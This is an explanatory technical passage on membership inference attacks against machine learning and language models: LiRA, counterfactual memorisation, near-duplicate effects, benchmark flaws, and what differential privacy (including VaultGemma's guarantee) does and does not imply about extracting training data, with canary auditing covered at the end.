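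### Scoring an attack

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the attacker says "member" whenever the loss falls below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more members but also flags more texts from outside the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

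Suppose an attack gives four members the scores 9, 6, 5 and 2, and four non-members the scores 7, 4, 3 and 1, where a higher score means "more likely a member":

| The attacker flags scores above | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 4.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |

The last column shows the advantage, calculated with the same formula as for ciphers. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. In this example that happens in 11 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

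Carlini and colleagues argue that neither accuracy nor AUC is a good measure of a threat to privacy. They compare an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have an overall accuracy of 50.05%, and so an advantage of 0.001, but only the first can expose anybody. Cryptographers have little need to distinguish the two, since a cipher that allowed either would be insecure. Nobody expects ordinary machine learning to keep an attacker's advantage as small as a cipher must, so it matters which people the leakage affects.

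The loss attack shows how misleading accuracy can be. Against an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, it was right 60% of the time, but it was good only at recognising non-members. Among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. A low false-positive rate matters even more when members are rare. Suppose an investigator checks 100,000 documents, and the model was trained on 1,000 of them. An attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 100 members and 990 non-members, so about ten in eleven of the flagged documents are non-members. An attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% flags 50 members and about 10 non-members.

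### Models trained with and without the text

The loss attack does badly because some texts are easier to predict than others. A model may have a low loss on a standard software licence that it never trained on, and a high loss on a strange poem that it did. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, corrects for this by asking how well similar models predict the same text:

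1. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that about half of them train on the text and half do not.
2. The attacker records how well each model predicts the text, and fits one bell curve to the results from models that trained on it and another to the results from those that did not.
3. The attacker measures how well the target model predicts the text, and compares the heights of the two curves at that point.

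If $s$ is the target model's result, the score is

$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{with}}(s)}{p_{\text{without}}(s)}$$

Suppose a letter containing Alice's ID has an average loss of 2.0 in models that trained on it and 2.3 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If its loss in the target model is 2.1, it is one standard deviation from the first average and two from the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, in favour of membership. A licence with a loss of 0.5 in both groups would have a ratio of about 1, although the simple loss attack would rate it as much more likely to be a member than Alice's letter because its loss is lower.

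In tests on image classifiers of this kind, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The best earlier attack found 2.2%, and the loss attack found none. The gains were smaller for a small language model trained on Wikipedia sentences, where LiRA found 1.4% and the loss attack 0.1%. LiRA is still widely regarded as the best attack of its type at very low false-positive rates, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026).

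The same two groups of models can also measure how much a text affects training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a text $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M(\text{model trained with } x,\, x)] - \mathbb{E}[M(\text{model trained without } x,\, x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over models trained on random subsets of the data. $M$ is the share of the text's tokens that a model ranks first, given the true text up to that point. If models get 70% of the tokens in Alice's letter right after training on it, and 40% otherwise, its counterfactual memorisation is 0.3. The models trained without the letter show how far general knowledge of language goes, and subtracting their score leaves what the letter itself added.

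Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets. Each model saw a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. A document's score is how much more accurately the models trained on it predicted its text than the other models did. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, and a news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. An automated post about stock options scored only 0.04 because many other posts followed the same template. The most difficult texts also scored low, since even models trained on them predicted them badly.

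These models were trained for 60 passes over their data, so the scores are weak evidence of how much a large commercial model memorises. The score is also an average over many training runs, so it describes how a training method tends to handle a text, whereas LiRA tests one particular model.

### How well the tests work on language models

Training hundreds of large language models as reference models is too expensive for most researchers, so they have mostly used attacks that don't need any. These attacks often do little better than guessing, which could mean that they are weak or that language models leak little about membership. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters,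 on web text.

They first copied ordinary practice. Each model went through its data once, which is called one epoch, and had about 20 training tokens per parameter, the amount that a well-known rule recommends. LiRA with 128 reference models gave these results:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
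| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

A cipher that allowed even the lowest of these scores would count as broken. But the highest score is poor evidence that a particular text was a member, since a non-member outscores a member in three pairs out of ten. Hayes and colleagues had expected the line to be roughly flat and could not fully explain its shape. When they instead gave every model the same amount of data, larger models were consistently more vulnerable.

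The attack worked much better when models trained on the same data repeatedly. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs. But the AUC sometimes exceeded 0.7 after a single epoch. It reached 0.753 when a model of that size trained once on about a million texts, a seventh of the recommended amount.

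LiRA's results for single texts were also unstable. Its chance of identifying a given member had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between runs, which differed in things like the order of the training data. Members were easier to identify if they were long or came late in training.

The number of copies matters even more than the number of epochs in these experiments. The makers of *Hubble* inserted texts into the training data of their models between 0 and 256 times, choosing the number for each text at random. The simple loss attack then gave these AUCs for their largest model, which has eight billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens:

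| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The same project gives some direct support to the argument from cryptography. In a model trained on less data, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to produce a statistically significant drop in loss, but a test of whether the model reproduced the passages detected nothing until there were 16 copies.

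### Which tokens leaked

A successful attack on Alice's letter might depend on her ID or on an unusual turn of phrase in the opening paragraph. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, try to tell these apart by scoring each token separately. Their method builds on RMIA, an attack that compares a text with a pool of other texts. At the token level, the pool is simply every other token the model could have chosen. The score for a token $x$ is

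$$\log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

The first term measures how much more probable the token is under the target model than under the reference models. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the target model's predictions across all possible tokens at that position differ from those of the reference models.

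Averages over a whole text can hide a leak. Suppose the first term is 8 bits for each of the three tokens of Alice's ID and zero for the other 197 tokens of her letter. The average is 0.12 bits per token. It would be the same if every token gained 0.12 bits, but then the ID would still be almost impossible to guess.

Tao and Shokri fine-tuned models on synthetic documents with the personal details marked. They found that a document's average score was only weakly related to the score of its private tokens, and two of the ten highest-scoring documents contained no private details at all. In this dataset, private tokens scored slightly lower on average than the rest. A high AUC could therefore come mostly from text that doesn't need protection.

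Averaging the token scores gave a membership test about as good as scoring whole texts, with an AUC of 0.804 against 0.822 after four epochs of fine-tuning. This does not show that the method identifies the right tokens. Whether it does depends on the reference model. For models that had only been pretrained, Tao and Shokri used a small model after a single training step as their reference. Such a model has learned almost no language, so an ordinary word like "the" can get a high score merely because the target model has learned English. A heatmap made with that reference would be a poor guide to where Alice's data leaked.

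### Tests that detected dates

The coin flip makes the membership game fair, but many published tests left it out. Researchers who had not trained the model compared texts that were probably in its training data with texts published too late to be included. An attack could then succeed by telling old texts from new ones.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, beat published attacks without using the model at all. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after 2022 as non-members. The best published attack found 43.2% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%. Checking whether every date in the text fell before 2023 found 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on which words appeared found 94.7%.

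Blind attacks of this kind beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. Even a gap of one month was enough for such an attack to work, because scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a deadline that month. The published scores therefore provide no evidence about whether the models leaked their training data.

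The cipher game guards against this kind of mistake by requiring the two messages to be the same length. Membership tests similarly need members and non-members to match in date, topic and style, but matching texts by hand is unreliable. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that most of the newer benchmarks it checked still had severe differences between members and non-members.

Random assignment solves the problem. *Hubble* chose at random which texts to insert, so there is no systematic difference between inserted and omitted texts for a blind attack to exploit. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, pairs documents of similar length and difficulty and randomly selects one from each pair to insert. This method requires control over training, so an author who suspects a company of having used their novel cannot apply it afterwards. The author also cannot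 train the ideal reference, which is the same model without the novel, and the OLMo 2 study notes that an attack gets weaker as its reference becomes less like that ideal.

### Near-duplicates

Even with a fair coin, it can be unclear what counts as a member. A news agency's report may appear on fifty websites with small changes. If a model trained on forty-nine versions, an attacker who tests the fiftieth will probably get a strong signal of membership, although that version was never in the training data.

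Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured this with 200 groups of near-identical news articles and many fine-tuned copies of Pythia 2.8B. They varied separately whether a model trained on the exact article and whether it trained on the near-copies:

| What differs between the models | What stays the same | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The exact article | No near-copies | 0.87 |
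| The near-copies | No exact article | 0.98 |
| The exact article | Near-copies present | 0.75 |

A standard membership test makes only the first comparison. When Liu and colleagues set LiRA to a false-positive rate of 1% in that way and then applied it to models that had trained only on the near-copies, it wrongly flagged the exact article 99.7% of the time. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining barely reduced the errors. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the article caused far fewer errors, about 10% with a threshold meant to allow 5%.

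One reply is to broaden the definition of a member. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) counts a text as a member if the model trained on anything within a chosen distance of it. Under that definition, the 99.7% are mostly correct answers, and it hardly matters to Alice which copy of her letter exposed her. But somebody has to choose the distance, and excluding similar texts from the non-members can make a test too easy. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that non-member code from GitHub shared on average 76.9% of its 7-grams, or runs of seven consecutive units, with the training data. Keeping only non-members with at most 20% overlap raised the AUC from 0.690 to 0.908. The remaining non-members were unusual code, so the attack could again succeed by recognising a type of text.

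Repetition also has opposite effects on different measures. In *Hubble*, texts with more copies were easier to detect, but Zhang and colleagues found that documents with more near-duplicates had lower counterfactual memorisation, with a correlation of −0.39. These results are compatible because *Hubble* compares texts with all their copies in the training data to texts with none, whereas Zhang and colleagues remove one document and leave its near-duplicates in. A low score for a common licence means that one more copy made little difference, and the models may still have memorised its wording. A tester therefore has to decide whether the coin should control one document or every copy of it.

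### What one bit leaves out

An attacker who wins the membership game learns one bit, that the model trained on the text. That bit is the secret for the patients in the infectious-disease clinic, but it may reveal nothing new about Alice if everyone knows that she writes letters to the company that trained the model. She wants to know whether the model leaks her ID.

The cipher game also ends with a one-bit guess, but it tests whether the cipher hides every detail of a message, because the attacker may pick two messages that differ in a single digit. In the membership game, the model is trained either with Alice's letter or without it, so any part of the letter could be responsible for a win.

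The version of the game that tests for a detail within a text can answer Alice's question if the tester writes two letters that differ only in the ID and lets the coin decide which one the model trains on. *Hubble* includes a similar test for wording. It takes pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, inserts a randomly chosen sentence from each pair into the training data, and checks whether the model gives that sentence a higher probability than the other. The tester needs control over training, as with canaries, and has to know in advance which detail to vary.

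The guess is also a poor measure of how much leaked. LiRA's score measures confidence, so a tiny change in loss can produce a high score if the reference models rarely differ by that much. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA recognised a text and how easily anyone could extract it. Counterfactual memorisation and the compression measure are better for measuring the amount of leakage, although their average over a text can hide the few tokens that matter.

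### Failed attacks

A successful attack sets a lower limit on how much a model leaks, but a failed one, like a failed attack on a cipher, doesn't show that other attacks would fail. When Carlini and colleagues tested the loss attack on their image datasets, it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their own attack, LiRA, found 8.4% of the members in one of the same tests, so someone who had run only the loss attack might have wrongly called the classifiers private. Carlini and colleagues warned that training methods that had held up against earlier attacks might fail against LiRA.

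LiRA is not guaranteed to be the best possible test either. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, shows that a likelihood ratio gives the best possible test at any fixed false-positive rate. But applying it here would require the probability of all the trained model's weights, both with and without the example in the training data. Nobody can calculate that, so LiRA computes the ratio from a single number, such as the loss, and discards everything else.

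An attack's success depends heavily on which of the model's outputs it uses. Against one of Hayes and colleagues' models, LiRA had an AUC of 0.678 when it used the loss and 0.576 when it used the model's raw output scores. The best attack also depends on how many reference models the attacker has. With four, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594, while with 64, LiRA had 0.678 and RMIA 0.658. (Tao and Shokri object that this version of RMIA differed from the original.) Hayes and colleagues reasonably treat their results as a ceiling for weaker attacks, but stronger attacks could exceed them.

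Cryptographic definitions of security cover every feasible attacker, and cryptographers prove that their schemes meet these definitions. Ordinary training comes with no such proof. A developer who wants an upper limit on what membership attacks can achieve has to change the training procedure so that a limit can be proved, as in differentially private training.

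## What indistinguishability does and does not imply about extraction

Differential privacy limits how well any membership test can perform, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for the analysis of sensitive data. A training procedure, rather than any one model, is differentially private if adding or removing a single record barely changes the probability of any outcome. This protects some secrets very well against extraction, but a procedure can satisfy the definition perfectly and still produce a model that recites a text word for word. Developers nonetheless often treat the guarantee as protection against extraction.

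### What differential privacy guarantees

Training involves chance, since the software shuffles the data and may add random noise, so the same data can lead to many different models. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that are identical except that one has an extra record. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set $S$ of possible models,

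$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the two probabilities close together, and $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. In an example from *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024), $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0, so any given result is at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, times as likely with one person's data as without it. This bound holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, whereas most modern definitions of secure encryption assume that the attacker's computing power is limited.

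The usual way to get such a guarantee is to train with DP-SGD, a modified version of the standard training algorithm. At each step, ordinary training works out how each example in a batch would change the weights and applies the combined change. DP-SGD shrinks any contribution that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total. No single example can move the weights far, and the noise hides how far it moved them. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ and usually a worse model.

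To see what this means for membership tests, let $S$ be all the models for which an attacker would say that Alice's letter was a member. If the letter was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it was not, the same probability is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

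With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can catch at most 0.74% of members. The same reasoning applies to the answer "not a member", and the two constraints together limit the attacker's advantage to $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ when $\delta = 0$. For $\varepsilon = 2$ that limit is 0.76, which is far too high for a cipher.

### From membership to secrets

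The guarantee also limits how well an attacker can guess a secret inside a record. Suppose an attacker knows the whole training set apart from Alice's ID and has a particular number in mind. Before the attacker sees the model, the probability that this number is right is the prior, $p_0$, so the odds are $p_0$ to $1 - p_0$. If the guarantee covers replacing one record with another, the model is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to result from a letter with that number as from a letter with any other. Seeing the model can therefore multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Converting the odds back into a probability, and allowing for the exceptions, gives

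$$\Pr[\text{the guess is right}] \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p_0} + \delta$$

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, prove a more general version that also covers attacks on many people at once and guesses that are only approximately right.

For Alice's random nine-digit ID, $p_0$ is $10^{-9}$. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 0$, the limit is 148/(147 + 1,000,000,000), or about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the attacker instead had a 40% chance of guessing the secret to begin with, and $\varepsilon$ were only 0.1, the limit would be 1.105/(0.105 + 2.5), or about 0.42. The same formulas give the other entries here:

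| $\varepsilon$ | Largest membership advantage | Best chance of guessing a random nine-digit ID | Best chance of guessing a secret with a 40% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 in 905 million | 42% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1 in 368 million | 64% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1 in 135 million | 83% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1 in 6.7 million | 99% |

At $\varepsilon = 5$, the guarantee gives almost no protection against membership inference, since it allows a test that is right 99.3% of the time. It still protects Alice's ID well, because an attacker's chance of guessing the ID grows by a factor of at most 148 and so stays tiny. In Smith's terms, the model leaks at most 7.2 of the ID's 29.9 bits. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, nobody can reliably tell whether a record was in the training data, but an attacker can still guess the 40% secret about as often as before.

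A long record is much harder to guess than a nine-digit number, which helps explain why weak guarantees have held up so well against reconstruction. Swanberg and colleagues note that the best attacks have failed against models trained with $\varepsilon$ from 100 to a billion.

They also calculated how small $\varepsilon$ must be to keep the risk tolerable. They measured risk as the attacker's improvement over the prior, divided by the largest improvement possible, and wanted to keep it below 0.05. For random nine-digit numbers, $\varepsilon$ could be as high as 17.8. For names in Enron emails, some of which an attacker could guess from the surrounding text, it had to be 2.37 or less. For nine-digit passwords, the limit was 0.25, because so many people choose 123456789. A developer who tests only with random canaries might therefore pick an $\varepsilon$ that gives little protection to people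 with predictable secrets.

Calculations like these depend on which limit the developer uses. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the older limits were too pessimistic and inconsistent with one another. Swanberg and colleagues report tighter limits than theirs.

### Secrets in several records

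All these figures assume that the secret appears in one record. If Alice's ID is also in a form she filled in and an email that quotes her letter, removing one of the three leaves the other two. Getting from a training set with $k$ such records to one with none takes $k$ steps, and each step can change a probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The limit for the whole group therefore uses $e^{k\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 0$, it rises quickly:

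| Records that contain the ID | Best chance of guessing it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 135 million |
| 3 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 830 |
| 10 | 1 in 3 |

Removing duplicate documents helps only so much, because ten quite different documents can contain the same number.

The true risk may be well below these limits, because chaining the worst case $k$ times can describe an attack that no real procedure would allow. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) calls such conversions generally loose and analyses the effect of all $k$ records directly. For membership, *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) derives an exact limit on the advantage when $\delta = 0$, which is $1 - e^{-k\varepsilon/2}$ for an even number of copies. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the largest possible advantage is 0.24 for one copy and 0.92 for ten, so even the exact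 limit guarantees little protection for a text that many records repeat.

### Two counterexamples

A training procedure could ignore its data and always return the same model, which responds to every prompt with the same famous poem. This procedure satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0$. No membership test can do better than guessing, even for a training set that contains the poem, yet anyone can get the whole poem with one prompt.

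Strictly speaking, that model has not memorised the poem from its training data, because it would recite the poem even without that data. Real models can behave in nearly the same way through memorisation. If a model has learned a poem from thousands of web pages, a test of whether it trained on one particular page would give almost no evidence either way, even though the model can output the entire poem.

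In the reverse case, a model answers "yes" to every prompt if Alice's letter was in its training data and "no" if it was not. An attacker can tell with certainty whether the letter was in the data, so the advantage is 1. But the model never outputs any other word, so nobody can extract her ID or any sentence of the letter from it.

The yes-or-no model closely resembles the cipher that hides every digit of a salary but reveals whether it exceeds $100,000. The model that recites the poem also fits the cryptographic definitions, which do not count a lucky guess at a predictable message as a failure of the cipher. But people who worry about extraction often object when a model outputs a protected text, however predictable it was.

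### The theorems of Liu, Evans and Xiong

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu and colleagues set out to prove this separation formally. They start from a chain of results by Salem and colleagues, which shows that if no attacker can tell which of two chosen records a model trained on, then reconstruction, membership inference and attribute inference are also limited. Liu and colleagues argue that these results do not cover extraction. Reconstruction measures how much the model improves on the attacker's prior, while extraction depends on the absolute probability that the model produces the text.

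One of their theorems holds that resistance to distinguishing does not imply resistance to extraction, and another holds the reverse. Both proofs compare the limit on the membership advantage with the limit on reconstruction, which they use as a limit on extraction. With $\delta = 0$, the extraction limit is the higher of the two when

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} < \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p_0}$$

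which simplifies to

$$p_0 > \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{3e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

The right-hand side is always below 1/3, so any prior above 1/3 satisfies the condition. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $p_0 = 0.4$, for example, the limits are 0.05 for membership and 0.42 for extraction. With a prior below 1/3, the extraction limit is higher only if

$$\varepsilon < \ln\left(\frac{1 - p_0}{1 - 3p_0}\right)$$

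For some priors below 1/3, this logarithm exceeds the upper bound of 1.94 that Liu and colleagues give. It is about 1.95 at $p_0 = 0.3$ and 4.2 at $p_0 = 0.33$, and it grows without limit as $p_0$ approaches 1/3. This slip doesn't affect the conclusion.

A more serious weakness is that the proofs compare two upper limits, and a high limit on extraction doesn't mean that any model reaches it. In the example, 0.40 of the 0.42 was already there before the attacker saw the model. The two counterexamples are better evidence because the actual risks differ in them, not just the limits.

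### Whether the same texts are at risk

Contrived models show that the two risks can occur separately, but not that they usually do. Hayes and colleagues tested LiRA, the membership attack that compares a model with many reference models, on a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass over about seven million texts. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most strongly, 713 were members, so it was clearly detecting something about the training data.

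Hayes and colleagues then calculated how hard it would be to extract the 713 members, with the usual 50-token prefix and suffix. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. (They give its negative log-probability as about 5, which matches that number of tries if the logarithm is base 10, so that each try succeeds once in 100,000. With natural logarithms, about 340 tries would do.)

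This is good evidence that a membership attack can succeed without making extraction practical. It is weaker evidence about whether the two risks generally rise and fall together. A small model that has seen each text once can reproduce very little of its training text, so there was hardly any extraction for LiRA to predict.

The relationship also depends on how the membership test scores a text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails and compared four scores with the difficulty of extraction:

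| Score | What it uses | Adjusts for how predictable the text is? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model's average loss on the text | No |
| Min-K | The loss on the least probable tokens | No |
| Zlib | The loss relative to the text's compressed size | Yes |
| Reference loss | The loss relative to another model's loss | Yes |

The two unadjusted scores tracked extraction much more closely than the adjusted ones. Of the four scores, the reference loss was the best at identifying members and the worst at predicting extraction.

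Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of a standard disclaimer from 0.4 to 0.5, and that of a strange personal email from one in $10^{15}$ to one in $10^{9}$. The email has become a million times as probable, so an adjusted score gives strong evidence that the model trained on it. But a user would need, on average, about a billion tries to see the email and two to see the disclaimer. An unadjusted score ranks the disclaimer first, as an extraction test would.

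Much of the correlation for the unadjusted scores therefore arises because the loss on a passage and the ease of extracting it both depend on the passage's probability. Researchers who report that membership and extraction are correlated may have measured nearly the same quantity twice.

Liu and colleagues also found that some of the easiest texts to extract were repetitive form emails and notices, while others had distinctive wording that left few plausible continuations once the model had the prefix. Membership risk depended mainly on how much better the model predicted a text than the reference model did, and had little to do with the text's simplicity or repetition.

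Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, found a similar split by controlling how strange the text was. They had Google's Gemma 3 write invented office emails at various temperatures, with higher temperatures giving odder text. They planted 3,000 of these canaries in the Enron emails, held back 3,000 others, and fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the combined emails. The membership test compared each canary's probability before and after fine-tuning. The reconstruction test gave the model 50 tokens and checked its next ten, allowing up to five edits and subtracting the successes on the held-back canaries.

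Membership inference worked best on canaries generated at high temperatures, some of which were close to gibberish. Reconstruction worked best on those generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5, where the emails were easier to read. Mitchell and colleagues explain that a model is more likely to generate predictable text in the first place. Anyone choosing canaries to find the worst leakage therefore has to decide whether to test for membership inference or reconstruction.

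### A language model with a guarantee

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest open-weight language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The model has one billion parameters. Google trained it on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models, using DP-SGD with batches of about 518,000 examples. The privacy guarantee has $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

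These numbers apply to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or a document. Google's software packed the text into sequences of that length before training, so one sequence can contain several short documents or part of a long one. The guarantee compares training on a real sequence with training on a record that takes up a place in the data but contributes nothing to the weights. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) calls this a ghost record.

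The earlier formula does not apply directly because the comparison is with an empty record, but a simpler one does. If no other sequence contains Alice's ID, an attacker could guess it from a model trained on the ghost record with probability at most $p_0$, because that model learned nothing from her sequence. For a model trained on her real sequence, the guarantee limits the probability to $e^{\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta$, or about 7.5 in a billion.

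Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though it included most documents fewer than three times. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. If Alice's letter appeared seven times, the limit for her ID would be about one in 800. For a novel that fills a hundred sequences, the guarantee doesn't meaningfully limit an attacker's ability to tell that the book was in the training data. The full protection applies only to a passage that occurs in a single sequence, so it doesn't cover a famous passage that hundreds of websites quote.

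Google also ran the usual prefix test on about a million training samples. It found no memorisation in VaultGemma, even when it counted suffixes with up to 10% of their tokens changed. Every earlier Gemma model it tested had memorised some text. The result is impressive because VaultGemma probably saw many passages more than once, but the test covered only one way of prompting.

The model is considerably weaker than its ordinary counterpart, Gemma 3 1B. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B scored 40%. Google compares its overall performance to that of GPT-2, which is about five years older. Low ability alone is unlikely to explain the lack of memorisation, because researchers extracted training text from GPT-2 in 2021.

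Rarely stated facts are hard for a private model to learn for the same reason that Alice's ID is. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, Wikipedia supported about 40% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50% for Gemma 3 1B. The largest GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, although those Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

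In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over a set of invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without added noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Formally, a guarantee that weak gives no protection to a fact repeated in 60 records. DP-SGD can evidently suppress repeated text far more than its guarantee implies, at least in a small model with little data.

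Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with differential privacy. Extraction was lower than with ordinary training, but making $\varepsilon$ smaller did not reduce it by several orders of magnitude, and 10-token sequences remained much easier to extract than 50-token ones. They take this as support for their claim that limiting distinguishability does not prevent extraction. Some of the text that remained extractable may have been text the model could predict without training on it, since they also found that some emails outside the training data were easy to extract.

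### Auditing with canaries

A proof limits what an attacker can learn only if the developer implemented the procedure correctly. To check this, an auditor plants a random selection of canaries in the training data, trains the model, and measures how well a membership test separates the planted canaries from the ones held back. If the test catches 30% of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least 30, ignoring $\delta$ and sampling error. The true $\varepsilon$ is then at least 3.4, which would refute a claim that it is 2.

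Early audits trained the model many times, with and without a canary, which is impractical for a large language model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes newer methods that plant many independent canaries in a single run, so that each canary is a separate trial.

Audits often find far less leakage than the proven bound allows. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), a test on image classifiers with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 8 measured only 0.15 when the canaries were random images, and 0.39 when an optimisation program designed them. We can't tell from the audit alone how much of the remaining gap comes from a weak attack and how much from a loose bound.

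Swanberg and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 canaries, each with a secret chosen from ten possibilities, and had an attacker combine the model's probabilities with the prior. They also calculated how well the best possible attacker would do against a simplified version of the noise. For secrets chosen uniformly at random, this attacker came very close to the theoretical limit, while the attack on the real model did much worse at $\varepsilon = 10$. The weak attack therefore explained most of the gap in that case. It may have done worse because it used only the final weights and missed anything the model had learned early and then forgotten.

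Mitchell and colleagues show that an auditor could easily be misled. They fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model with so little noise that it performed as well as one trained normally. They express leakage as a number $\mu$. The attacker's task is as hard as telling whether a value came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on $\mu$, both with a standard deviation of 1. At $\mu = 1.35$, an attacker can correctly identify 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. The proof guaranteed only that $\mu$ was below about 13,000, or below 572 under more realistic assumptions about how often training used each example, and neither bound offers any protection.

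But the audit found $\mu$ below 1.35 with every older type of canary, including random tokens, real emails and templates with invented personal details. Only some of the canaries that Gemma wrote gave a higher $\mu$. An auditor who used only the older types would have found no cause for concern at a noise level that Mitchell and colleagues consider unsafe. Because they planted each canary only once in this test, even their best canaries could not be used to measure how much the model leaked about a secret that appears in many records.

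## Calibrating extraction against text the model never saw

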